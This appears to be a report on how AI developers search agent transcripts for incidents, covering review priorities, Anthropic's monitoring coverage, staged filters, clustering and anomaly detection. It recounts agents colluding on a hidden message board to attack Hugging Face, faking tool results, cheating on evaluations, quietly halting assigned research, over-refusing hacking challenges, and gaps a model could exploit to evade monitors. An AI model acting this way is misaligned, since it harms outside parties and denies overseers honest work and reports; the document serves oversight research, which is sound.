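The score works poorly when probabilities are very small. For example, a short contractor conversation about biology might have a one in 10 million chance of having given someone substantial help towards a weapon. If an attack with that weapon scores 50 million for severity, finding the conversation now would prevent half the expected harm, and reading it takes five minutes, the priority is 0.5, which ties with the case of the person who may be in crisis. If the probability is one in a billion, the priority is 0.005 and the conversation ranks below the January test.

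Nobody can tell which of these probabilities is right. If reviewers read all 133 million contractor conversations and found no misuse, they could only conclude, by the rule of three, that the rate is below about one in 44 million. If all those conversations had a priority of 0.5, reading them would occupy more than 6,000 people for a year while nearly everything else waited, so the guess about severity would determine the whole search.

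Lowering the cost of reviewing such records is better than ignoring them, because a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous harm may still be large. An AI reviewer can read a short conversation for a small fraction of what a person's time costs, which raises the record's priority in proportion. Anthropic did roughly this when it had Sonnet 5 read the contractors' messages and left 92 transcripts for its staff. A developer can also reserve a fixed share of reviewers' time for possible catastrophes, set openly and in advance. People can then debate the size of the share, and a doubtful severity estimate can't use up the rest of the reviewers' time.

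Records that nobody has examined cause the opposite problem. If reviewers estimate *P* from past findings, a store they have never searched gets a probability of zero, and therefore a priority of zero. Nobody then reads it, so the estimate never changes. The feedback platforms were in roughly this position before April.

Relevant records may include files that don't look like records, such as a notebook shared by agents. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a notebook while they searched for training data that would look harmless to monitors but make a model misbehave. One agent had misgivings about work that resembled evading safety monitoring. It wrote in the notebook that it would stop looking for new techniques and only refine the old ones, and other agents read this and did the same. The automatic scores still looked normal. Three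 days later, somebody who thought progress was slow opened the notebook and found the decision. The agents had hidden nothing, but the researchers had been following the scores, datasets and summaries rather than the notebook.

One solution is to use the highest probability consistent with the evidence instead of the average of past findings. After *n* clean readings, that probability is about 3/*n*. Before any reading, the evidence sets no upper limit, so a new store goes to the front of the queue. Suppose incidents in the new store would score 10 for severity, with a *V* of 0.5 and a reading time of five minutes. After 30 clean readings, its priority is 0.1, close to that of the cluster run. After 300, it is 0.01, the same as the January test, and reviewers can turn to other work. This method spends some effort on stores that prove harmless, but the amount is small and shrinks as clean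 readings accumulate.

Known stores need a similar safeguard. If reviewers always take the highest-ranked record next, and new ones keep arriving, they will never reach the bottom of the queue. Every incident they find will be one that was ranked near the top, so they will have no way of learning that the ranking is wrong. A developer should therefore reserve part of the effort for a random selection of low-ranked records. Suppose that reviewers read 1,000 records a week and reserve a tenth of them for this selection. Each week they leave unread the 100 least promising records they would otherwise have read, and over a year they read 5,200 randomly selected low-ranked ones. If all of those are clean, probably no more than about 6 in 10,000 of that year's low-ranked records show an incident that the reviewers would have recognised. If reviewers also note each record's chance of selection,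 they can weight their findings to account for the unequal chances.

The reserve matters even more if a model might try to avoid attention, because a model that can predict which records nobody reads could limit its worst behavior to those records. thezvi objects to any such "safe zones" and would give every output, however harmless it looks, a small random chance of review.

### How much of its internal traffic Anthropic reads

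Anthropic already applies similar priorities to its staff's use of Claude. Its August risk report gives the share of each type of traffic that its offline monitors read. Two outside accounts of the report, thezvi's (which shortens the company's wording) and the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, give the same figures. The monitors are Claude Opus 4.6, which sees only the monitored model's outputs, including its reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8, which also sees the prompts. In the table, a scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop. The last column gives the chance that a monitor reads at least one record of an incident that left 100 records, all in that row's type of traffic.

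| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share read | Chance of reading at least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with reasoning, from the most common agent scaffolds | Opus 4.6 | All | 100% |
| Tool calls that might have a real impact, from the most common coding scaffolds | Opus 4.8 | 25% | Over 99.9% |
| Other outputs with reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6 | 5% | 99.4% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8 | 0.2% | 18% |
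| Everything else | Opus 4.8 | 0.02%, not consistently | 2% |

Opus 4.8 also reads whatever Opus 4.6 has flagged. The monitors cover most internal users and skip some non-coding uses, though Anthropic logs most of that traffic. A further stage filters out common false alarms and summarises what remains. Researchers read about 50 trajectories a week, each the full course of one run. By thezvi's reading, the extra filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discards most of the true alarms.

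The 18 per cent comes from the detection formula for random samples, with a sampled share of 0.002 and 100 incident records:

1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 0.18.

So if an incident leaves 100 records, there is a more than 80 per cent chance that the monitor reads none of them. The incident would have to leave about 1,500 records for the monitor to have a 95 per cent chance of reading at least one.

A reviewer who reads one of the records may also fail to recognise the incident. In the earlier example of the hospital's passwords, each run looked like office work, and a reviewer would have needed to see at least two to suspect a connection. If 0.2 per cent of the records belong to the incident, the chance of drawing two or more in a sample of 100 is only 1.7 per cent. If each of those records contains something suspicious but the monitor notices it only half the time, the chance of detecting the incident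 falls from 18 per cent to under 10.

The one in 500 chance for each run assumes that the monitor samples whole runs. The accounts use the word "traffic", which may well mean individual calls to the model. If so, the monitor has an 86 per cent chance of reading at least one call from a run of 1,000, but that call may be a harmless step.

These chances matter to Anthropic's case that it would notice a model trying to do serious damage inside the company. A LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* (2026), sets out the steps: a harmful model would probably make many attempts, many of them would fall in monitored traffic, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff could then limit the harm. This is fairly persuasive for agents on the common scaffolds, provided that the monitors recognise the attempts they read. It is weak for traffic of which only 0.2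 per cent is read, which is where the recent cyber incidents happened, according to the commentary. It does not help with a model that needs only one attempt. Anthropic limits this part of its case to harm that it could reverse, and argues separately about the rest.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts occur at random, but a model might choose when to make them. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in the monitoring, and that there are simple ways to switch the monitoring off. Its models did not name these when asked to guess the most important weaknesses. A METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March found several more weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

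On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had extended its offline monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". It admitted that its earlier work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had monitored some high-risk tests, a few in real time, but had mostly only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since run monitors on transcripts from its recent internal tests of unreleased models, and it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The announcement gives no percentage for "most", so outsiders cannot tell what the 18 per cent figure is now. According to the commentary, two weeks earlier the monitoring still did not cover every employee or every use of the most sensitive clusters.

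## Filtering in stages for a known kind of incident

A developer that knows what kind of incident it is looking for can filter its records in stages, starting with a quick scan of every record and passing those it flags to slower, closer review. Anthropic would have had to read about a third of its 481 million transcripts, sampled at random, for a good chance of seeing even one incident run. With a staged filter, it found all four known incidents again after an AI reviewer had read less than 2 per cent of the transcripts.

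### From a description to a list of traces

The search begins with a description of the behaviour that is specific enough for a reader to decide whether a given transcript shows it, such as "During a test, the model got into a computer system that belongs to someone outside the company." "Hacking" is too vague, because two reviewers could disagree about half the transcripts from a security test.

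The searchers then list the traces that such an event would leave. The model must have contacted an outside machine, so the transcript should contain a public internet address or the name of a website. The model probably used a password or exploited a software flaw. It may also have remarked in its chain of thought that the target looked real. Contact with an outside machine is the most useful trace for a first scan because every break-in to an outside system over the internet requires it, while a model can easily break in without remarking on the target.

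A scan that takes little computing power then looks for the chosen traces in every record. It is usually a pattern search, which matches text against a formula such as "four numbers separated by dots" and needs no language model. An AI reviewer reads each matching record and decides whether it shows the behaviour, and people read the records it passes on. Many harmless records will match a trace as common as a web address. The later stages can remove those records, but they cannot recover an incident that the first scan missed.

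### How the stages' errors combine

Suppose an archive holds 10 million transcripts, of which 100 show the incident. The scan catches 90 per cent of the incidents and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless transcripts. The AI reviewer recognises 90 per cent of the incidents that reach it and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless transcripts it reads. Human reviewers then recognise 95 per cent of the incidents that reach them.

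| Stage | Transcripts read | Incidents among them | Incidents passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern search | 10,000,000 | 100 | 90 |
| AI reviewer | 200,088 | 90 | 81 |
| People | 2,081 | 81 | 77 |

Overall recall is the product of the stages' recalls:

*R* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃ = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

The search loses nearly a quarter of the incidents, even though each stage seems to perform well on its own. If the AI reviewer and the people made no mistakes, the search would still find only 90 incidents, because the other ten never reached them.

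In return, people have far less to read. The rates of mistaken flags multiply too, so only 2 per cent of 1 per cent of the harmless transcripts, or one in 5,000, reach a person. If the developer had skipped the scan and given all 10 million transcripts to the AI reviewer, people would have had about 100,000 to read instead of 2,081. The share of transcripts that show an incident rises from one in 100,000 in the archive to one in 2,200 after the scan and one in 26 after the AI reviewer.

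Each recall in the formula must be measured on the records that reach that stage. Suppose the developer tested the reviewer separately, on all 100 incidents, and found that it missed ten. The two stages together find 90 incidents if those are the same ten that the scan drops, perhaps because their transcripts are incomplete, but only 80 if they are ten different ones. Multiplying the separately measured recalls gives 81 in both cases. The only way to tell which case applies is to check what the reviewer misses among the records the scan flags.

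The same caution applies to mistaken flags. The transcript of an authorised hacking exercise contains internet addresses and reads like an attack, so both stages may well flag it by mistake. Where this happens often, people have more to read than they would expect from multiplying the two stages' rates of mistaken flags.

### Setting the threshold

If the first stage is a classifier, the developer chooses the score at which it flags a record. A lower threshold catches more incidents and sends more harmless records to the next stage. These invented figures are for the same archive:

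| Flag at a score of | Sent to the AI reviewer | Incidents among them | Extra records per extra incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 60 | 167 |
| 0.5 | 200,000 | 90 | 6,333 |
| 0.2 | 1,000,000 | 97 | 114,000 |
| 0.05 | 4,000,000 | 99 | 1,500,000 |

The last column is the best guide to choosing a cutoff. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 takes about 114,000 more AI readings for each extra incident that gets through the filter. The AI reviewer wrongly passes on 1 per cent of those, so people have about 1,140 more transcripts to read, which takes 380 hours at 20 minutes each. That seems worthwhile for finding a break-in at an outside company. Going down to 0.05 requires about 5,000 hours of people's time per extra incident, and those hours would probably be better used on a different search.

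A pattern search has no score, but the choice of patterns has the same effect. Searching for any web address works like setting a low threshold. To reduce the workload, a developer might exclude sites that models use often, such as PyPI, which agents constantly install software from. The scan would then have caught Mythos 5's malicious upload to PyPI only because the model had also visited email providers and other sites along the way.

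### The scan of 481 million transcripts

After finding the January incident, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training environments, sub-agent logs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, which Anthropic described as "such as public IP addresses and web addresses", and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent. Claude reviewed all of these in the second stage. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

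To compare this cost with that of reading everything, we have to assume an average transcript length. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 runs of an AI agent, many with transcripts of more than 10,000 words. If transcripts in Anthropic's archive average 10,000 words, they average about 13,000 tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure and price text. Suppose also that reading a million tokens costs $3.

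| | Transcripts | Tokens | Cost of AI reading | Sent to people if 1% are wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 481 million | 6.3 trillion | $19 million | 4.8 million |
| After the first stage | 9.2 million | 120 billion | $360,000 | 92,000 |

The saving is about 52-fold if flagged transcripts are the same average length as the rest. They are probably longer, since a long transcript has more chances to contain a web address. If they are ten times as long on average, the second stage costs $3.6 million and reading everything costs $22 million, so the saving falls to sixfold.

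Either way, a large AI company could afford to have a model read the whole archive once. Human review is the greater difficulty, as the last column shows. At 20 minutes each, 4.8 million false flags would occupy nearly 900 people for a year, and even 92,000 would occupy 17. There were seven incident runs among the 9.2 million transcripts, or about one in 1.3 million. Anthropic does not say how many transcripts its staff read after the second stage, but Claude must have wrongly flagged far fewer than 1 per cent, or something else must have further reduced the number they had to read.

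The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the work "a forensic exercise on a scale almost no other developer could run". On these figures, another large developer could manage the AI reading. The search would be harder for a developer that had not kept its transcripts, or had kept them in separate stores that nobody could search together.

### What the negative result covers

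In the stores it scanned, Anthropic found no other transcripts in which the first stage recognised a sign of internet access and Claude judged the incident to be as bad as the four. This result does not cover several kinds of incident.

A model can cause harm inside the company's own network without using a public address. The sub-agent that deleted other people's jobs on a computing cluster could have done so, and a model could also falsify test results or damage training data without going online. The first stage would have excluded transcripts of such incidents, along with the other 472 million, unless they happened to mention a web address. Claude may have read those that did, but while searching for something else.

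Some internet access may leave no address in a transcript. For example, a command that installs a package by name can contact PyPI without containing a web address. Anthropic gives its two kinds of address as examples, so its patterns may also have covered such commands. The scan could also miss an incident if the part of the run that went online was never recorded.

The phrase "similar or worse severity" does not rule out milder incidents, and Anthropic gives no count of those. Its count of four also excludes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported from its own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic plans to assess that incident separately.

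The filter found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. But even if the four were a random sample of such incidents, the result would be consistent with a recall as low as 47 per cent, because a filter with that recall would find all four about 5 per cent of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The sample was not random, since all four incidents came from one partner's exercises and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the scan.

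Many training environments contain mock websites, whose addresses would set off the first stage. In the second stage, Claude therefore also had to tell real sites from mock ones, a hard judgement that Mythos 5 got wrong during its incident.

### Two selections from the same attack

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a rare case where people could measure how much a first filtering stage had missed. In July 2026 OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work alone, but many found that they could leave each other messages in Artifactory, the store from which they downloaded software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used it as a message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

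At first, OpenAI gave about 285 transcripts to the investigators, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research. It had selected the transcripts using a list of "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps". The indicators included mentions of Hugging Face's web domain and internal systems, the vulnerabilities the agents had used, and a rented server they had worked from.

OpenAI had copied the message board from Artifactory rather than from the transcripts. The investigators had this copy, so they could pick messages at random and check whether the agent that wrote each one was in their set. When OpenAI repeated this check on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, it could trace only 25 per cent to the 285 transcripts. Allowing for missed matches, the true share was perhaps 30 per cent.

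OpenAI then ran a much simpler search for every ExploitGym transcript from two models between 7 and 13 July that contained the name of the Artifactory folder followed by "zz". This produced 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the first set and brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators could now trace 99 of 100 random messages from the board to an agent in the set. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they could see a little over 90 per cent of the board's activity.

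The 285 transcripts were about 22 per cent of the final set and held 25 to 30 per cent of the attack messages. The elaborate list of indicators therefore did little better than picking the same number of transcripts at random from the final set. The single pattern did well because it matched something the agents needed to do, whereas an agent could spend days helping with the attack without mentioning a particular vulnerability. An agent had to use that folder to read or post a message on the board, and by the agents' own convention messages began with "zz", which put them at the top of a list sorted in reverse alphabetical order.

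That explanation is incomplete, because the folder name with "zz" was also on the first list. OpenAI may have required several indicators at once or searched fewer runs, but the investigators' report doesn't make clear which. Requiring several indicators is an easy mistake because it feels rigorous. If an incident independently leaves each of three traces 70 per cent of the time, requiring all three gives a recall of 34 per cent, while accepting any one of them gives 97 per cent.

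The simple pattern also had limits. The second search missed roughly 100 of the first 285 transcripts. Agents passed some messages by other routes, including a second folder and files on outside services, and the pattern would not have matched an agent that used only those. Nobody could have written the pattern before discovering the board.

The investigators found only after receiving the larger set that agents had faked the recorded results of some of their own tool calls, which at least 96 transcripts show. They also filtered this set in stages. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read all the transcripts twelve times, each time for a different behaviour, and rated every passage it picked out from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then studied the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest. One of the twelve searches was for agents that thought of warning a human. It returned ten passages,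 of which three to six were genuine, and none of those agents gave a warning.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. That total is more than the $360,000 assumed above for reading 9.2 million transcripts once. Many of the ExploitGym transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators went over them repeatedly. At $300 each, reviewing Anthropic's 9.2 million transcripts would have cost nearly $3 billion.

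### Building and correcting a filter

Seldom does anyone choose the right traces at the first attempt. Dubois and colleagues set out a procedure in seven steps and work through it with an example, in which AI agents had done unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking challenges:

1. Define the purpose. The researchers wanted to know whether they could trust the low scores.
2. Put the records into a database. They removed empty and incomplete runs, which left 1,247 transcripts from four models.
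3. Explore the records, first by hand. Some agents had declined to carry out steps they called too dangerous.
4. Refine the question and name the signals that would answer it. The question became how often agents refused, openly or by drifting off the task.
5. Develop a scanner, which is any automated method of detecting a pattern. Theirs was a language model that sorted each transcript into one of four kinds of refusal or non-refusal.
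6. Validate the scanner against labels from people.
7. Use the results, either to act on individual flags or to study the whole set.

Removing incomplete runs makes sense for measuring refusals, but it would be a mistake in a search for incidents, since a run may have crashed or stopped early because something went wrong.

During the third step, the researchers tried a pattern search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals and missed others, because models refuse in many different words. This suggests that a simple pattern search is a suitable first stage for traces with a fixed form, such as internet addresses, folder names and error messages. Software requires that form, so a pattern can match them reliably. Refusals and intentions to deceive have no fixed wording, so a search for those needs a language model from the start or a very broad set of patterns.

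The language-model scanner did much better. On 400 labelled samples, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.998 out of 1. During the check, the researchers also found that some agents had given up and claimed that the challenge was unsolvable. The definition of an indirect refusal didn't cover this, so they added it.

The researchers ran the example in Inspect Scout, a free tool that UK AISI built with a company called Meridian Labs. According to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, it can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel. Users can write their own scanners, as text patterns or questions for a language model, or use ready-made ones that look for refusals, failed commands and signs that a model has detected that it is being tested. A user can try a scanner on ten transcripts, correct it, then run it on more. Scout also compares the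 scanner's answers with human labels and has the model cite the messages behind each answer, so a person can go straight to them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government centre that evaluates AI models, contributed to the paper and the tool's design, as CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* explains.

CAISI had already used similar methods to search its old test records for cheating. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" AI reviewers. CAISI told some of its reviewers to flag any internet search, and others to flag any successful solution that differed from the expected one. People then read the flagged transcripts, and CAISI used their decisions to correct the instructions. It also ran several AI reviewers on the same transcript. When they disagreed, the rule was often unclear,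 and CAISI rewrote it.

Giving the reviewers more information also helped. They had trouble telling from a transcript whether the model had succeeded, so CAISI told them whether it had. False flags fell when CAISI gave the reviewers the intended solutions, and fell again when it gave the tested models clearer rules. For a search like Anthropic's, the equivalent would be telling the AI reviewer which machines belonged to the exercise.

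In one test, five models each tried to fix the same 498 real software faults. CAISI found two runs in which OpenAI's o3 had looked up a later version of the code and used it to write its fix. It found five more runs in which OpenAI's o4-mini had written code that passed the checks without properly fixing the fault. On a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 found the answer online three times and o3 once. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. People confirmed every case of successful cheating, but CAISI warns that its tool may have missed others. UK AISI treats its own more recent figures on cheating as lower bounds for the same reason, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

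### What legal document review can teach

Lawyers have a related problem when a court requires a company to hand over every document relevant to a case. The company may have millions of emails, and paying people to read them all is slow and expensive. Many firms now use technology-assisted review. Lawyers label a first batch of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a classifier learns from the labels and ranks the rest by likely relevance. The lawyers then read the top-ranked documents and retrain the classifier on their decisions, repeating this until new batches contain almost nothing relevant. CAISI's method is very similar, except that people's decisions change the reviewers' written instructions instead of retraining a classifier.

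Suppose one in 100 of a company's million emails is relevant. A random first batch of 1,000 contains about ten relevant emails, which is enough to start training the classifier. CAISI's seven cases in 2,490 attempts at the software faults, or about one in 360, are rarer but still common enough for this method to work. A random batch of 1,000 from the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first stage flagged would have about a one in 1,300 chance of including any of the seven incident runs. Reviewers would probably label batch after batch as harmless without finding a single incident to train the classifier on.

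A developer could instead start by training the classifier on the known incidents, but there are only seven runs, all from one partner's exercises. The classifier might learn to recognise those exercises and rank a break-in from any other setting near the bottom.

The lawyers' rule for when to stop searching also doesn't work when incidents are very rare. Lawyers take a run of empty batches as a sign that they have found most of the relevant documents. In a search for one-in-a-million incidents, the batches are empty from the beginning, whether the classifier is good or useless. Lawyers can also tolerate more misses, since courts generally ask only for a reasonable search. A missed email often matters little because others cover the same events, whereas a missed incident may be the only one of its kind.

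Retraining can still reduce false flags, because harmless examples are plentiful. After people have marked a thousand visits to mock websites as harmless, a classifier can learn to rank such visits lower. But it may also rank a real break-in lower if the transcript looks like an exercise, as Mythos 5's did.

It is safer to train the classifier on something more common that every incident of this kind must include, such as contact with a real machine outside the test, whether or not that contact was allowed. For rare behaviour, Dubois and colleagues similarly advise running a broader scanner first and having people label what it finds. If one flagged transcript in 200 showed such contact, a batch of 1,000 would give the classifier about five examples to learn from. People or a more capable AI reviewer would then look for break-ins only among the transcripts that the classifier ranked highly.

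## Finding kinds of incident that nobody has described in advance

A filter finds only what its author thought to describe, and some of the worst incidents are of a new kind. Before 2026, hardly anyone would have written a filter for AI agents that leave each other notes in a software store. OpenAI's agents began doing this in May, and in July about 700 of them used a message board made of such notes to attack Hugging Face.

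### Which filters would have caught the message board

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the first note came from an agent that lacked a file it needed during a training run. The agent guessed that another agent might have the file, so it wrote "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" to Artifactory, the software store.

A search for public internet addresses would have been little help. Agents in that training run had permission to use the web, so many harmless transcripts would have matched too, and a reviewer looking for break-ins would have had no reason to stop at the note. A search for software exploits would also have missed the note, because the agents didn't exploit any flaw to write their early notes. They used a shared Artifactory login that OpenAI had given them.

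A filter for something else led staff to the agents' message board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries to connect to many network ports to see which are open. Staff traced the sweep to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the run did not have to stop.

OpenAI believes that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about the message board. Wijk and colleagues quote one writing, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". But OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so the claim is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch another new kind of incident.

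### Grouping records by meaning

One way to search without a description is to sort records into groups and read a summary of each group. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built to do this with conversations:

1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers. Answers with similar meanings get vectors that are close together.
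3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into a chosen number of clusters. It assigns each vector to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats this until the clusters settle.
4. A language model reads sample conversations from each cluster and writes a title and summary.
5. The system arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, which staff can browse as a map.

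On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94 per cent in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so 481 million would cost about $235,000 at the same rate. Agent transcripts would usually cost more because they are usually much longer than chats.

Clio found a large cluster in which many different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. Clio normally discards clusters that come from only a few accounts, to protect privacy. Anthropic drops this rule in safety investigations because a small cluster may be important.

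The clusters depend heavily on the question asked in the first step. If OpenAI had asked what task each agent was working on, the July transcripts would have clustered by the software under attack, and the message board's users would have been scattered across those clusters. Asking what each agent did that its instructions did not mention would probably have grouped those users together. The searcher therefore still needs some idea of where a surprise might be, but it can be much vaguer than a filter requires.

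Some later systems cluster only known failures. *ProbeLLM* (2026) shows a language model the failures at the center of each cluster. It also shows failures from the cluster's edge, paired with similar cases that the tested model got right. The contrast helps the language model describe what went wrong. *ProbeAgent* (2026) produced 536 descriptions of failure modes from 1,244 failures in 347 artificial environments. In one failure mode, an agent transfers a customer to a human and then omits the required closing steps. Both systems need a way to tell failures from successes before clustering, which a developer searching for an unknown kind of incident does not have.

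### Seven runs among hundreds of millions

Clustering works badly for incidents as rare as the seven known runs in Anthropic's 481 million transcripts. If the developer sorts the archive into clusters of 10,000 transcripts and a language model reads 50 from each to write a summary, a single incident run has a 0.5 per cent chance of being read. Even if all four of the Opus 4.7 runs were in one cluster, the model would have only a 2 per cent chance of reading at least one of them. If it did read one, its summary of the cluster's common themes would probably leave it out.

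K-means puts every record in some cluster, so a break-in would probably be hidden in a large cluster of authorised hacking exercises. *ProbeLLM* uses HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of records and labels the rest as noise. A single unusual run might be labelled as noise, but if 1 per cent of the archive were too, reviewers would have 4.8 million transcripts to read. The four Opus runs could form their own cluster only if they resembled each other more than they resembled the exercises around them.

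Repeated behaviour is much easier to find. If the roughly 1,200 agents that used the July message board were in one cluster of 10,000, a sample of 50 would include about six of them on average, with a 99.8 per cent chance of including at least one.

The choice of which cluster members to read also affects what a reviewer finds. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) clusters training attempts by the changes they would make to the model being trained. A language model then reads the 16 attempts nearest each cluster's centre and judges whether they cheat, without being told the loophole beforehand. This suits a loophole that the trained model uses often, but the reviewing model would not read an attempt far from every centre. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

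### Looking for departures from a baseline

Anomaly detection looks for records that differ from what is normal. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on log analysis, describes the usual steps: divide the logs into sessions or time windows, turn each into numbers or text that a model can compare, and compute a score for how unusual it is. For an agent's run, the numbers might include its length, the tools it used, the machines it contacted and the amount of data it sent. A simple score for each is

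*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*,

where *x* is the run's value, and *m* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of past runs.

Some unusual behaviour can be detected without any calculation. Agents were supposed only to download software from Artifactory. The first known case of an agent writing an arbitrary file there was on 20 April, about three weeks before the first note. A rule that flagged the first write to any shared service might have caught this. Unusual volume was a much later sign, because agents had been exchanging notes for weeks before their activity made Artifactory unavailable on 4 July.

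Unusual records are mostly harmless. If a developer measures 20 unrelated features and flags the most extreme 0.1 per cent of runs on each, it will flag about 2 per cent of the 481 million runs, or 9.5 million. That is slightly more than the first stage of Anthropic's scan flagged, and the reviewers would not know what they were looking for.

The baseline may also include the behaviour the developer wants to find. Wijk and colleagues worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine about 18.8 million other entries in the Artifactory folder that held the main message board. They estimate from a sample that over 90 per cent were related to cheating on hacking tasks and under 5 per cent looked like ordinary use. A detector that used this folder as its baseline would have treated cheating as normal.

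Comparing attempts at the same task can make a strange shortcut easier to notice. A similar problem can arise here, though, because if most of the attempts cheat, the honest ones are the outliers. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) gives a language model a group of attempts and asks it to find the ones that cheat, varying the share of honest attempts in the group.

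An anomaly detector trained on anomalies that people have made or labelled is closer to a targeted filter, so even a high score is little guide to how well it would find a new kind of incident. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns the normal order and inputs of an agent's tool calls from network logs, so it does not need the chain of thought. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes that TraceAegis reported an F1 score above 0.94 but needs labelled templates for each scenario. *TrajAD* (2026) trains a detector on anomalies made by altering successful runs. The detector does better than general-purpose models, which struggle to tell the altered runs from normal ones.

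### What pass rates had hidden

Simple measurements can still be very informative when a behaviour is common. The UK AI Security Institute had nine anonymised models from two developers attempt 71 hacking challenges ten times each, producing 6,390 transcripts. The newest model from each developer solved 55 per cent of the challenges at least once. A pass rate does not show why attempts failed, so staff read a selection of failed attempts, measured the length and make-up of all the transcripts, and then searched for particular behaviours.

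| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Transcript length | About 30% of model B4's transcripts had around 800 messages, and 95% of its own messages in them were refusals |
| Tools used | B4 called the tool for submitting answers 60,000 times in 710 attempts, often to submit a refusal |
| Messages with a tool call | Under 75% for B1, B2 and B3, where full compliance would have given about 100% |
| Keyword search | 10% of B5's transcripts contained a standard refusal, and 31% contained a usage-policy warning |
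| Scan by a language model | On unsolved challenges, 20–60% of messages from B1, B2 and B3 called the task unsolvable, asked for more information or told the user what to do |

Because B4 refused some challenges, the institute could not tell whether it was able to solve them. Staff had noticed the refusals when reading transcripts by hand, and the transcript lengths showed how common they were. Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, so an 800-message transcript was not unusual in itself, but about 200 of B4's transcripts had nearly the same length. A detector that scored each transcript separately could easily have missed this pattern.

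The study is a limited guide to searching for incidents. The language model scanned only ten solved and ten unsolved challenges, and staff spot-checked its answers but did not measure its error rate. Scanning 90 long transcripts for one behaviour cost about £30, so scanning all 6,390 at that rate would cost over £2,000. The problems the study found were also common, and its measurements might have missed a single run in which a model broke into a real company.

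### Giving an AI reviewer an open question

An AI reviewer can also investigate a question such as "What did these agents do that nobody asked them to do?" The research organisation Transluce built a tool called Docent for this kind of work. According to Transluce's *Welcome to Docent*, in 2025 the tool could summarise, cluster and search transcripts, point out interesting behaviour and help users form hypotheses.

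Transluce used Docent to examine GPT-4o's attempts at InterCode, a set of hacking challenges, and found that the test environment lacked software packages that the agent was trying to use. Adding them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6 to 78 per cent. The improvement is good evidence for the diagnosis, because adding the packages might not have helped.

Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes a successor that does more of the investigation itself. The agent receives a question about a collection of runs and returns a report citing the runs behind each claim. It works through a plan with two main kinds of step. Query steps select or group runs using stored data, such as the model's name or score, and reading steps have a language model read the results. For example, if one version of a model scored worse than another, the agent could find the tasks where the scores fell and read those transcripts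 for a cause.

Reviewing a random sample of transcripts would probably have found the July message board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in those tests. If the number was 30,000, about 4 per cent used the board, and a random sample of 75 transcripts would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from an agent that used it. The reviewer would only have needed to notice that agents meant to work alone were talking to each other, without knowing to look for a message board.

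Open-ended review can also recognise an incident that happened only once, which clustering can't do reliably, but only if the reviewer reads the run where it happened. To avoid reading the whole archive, a developer can have the reviewer read only the unusual runs and a random sample of the rest.

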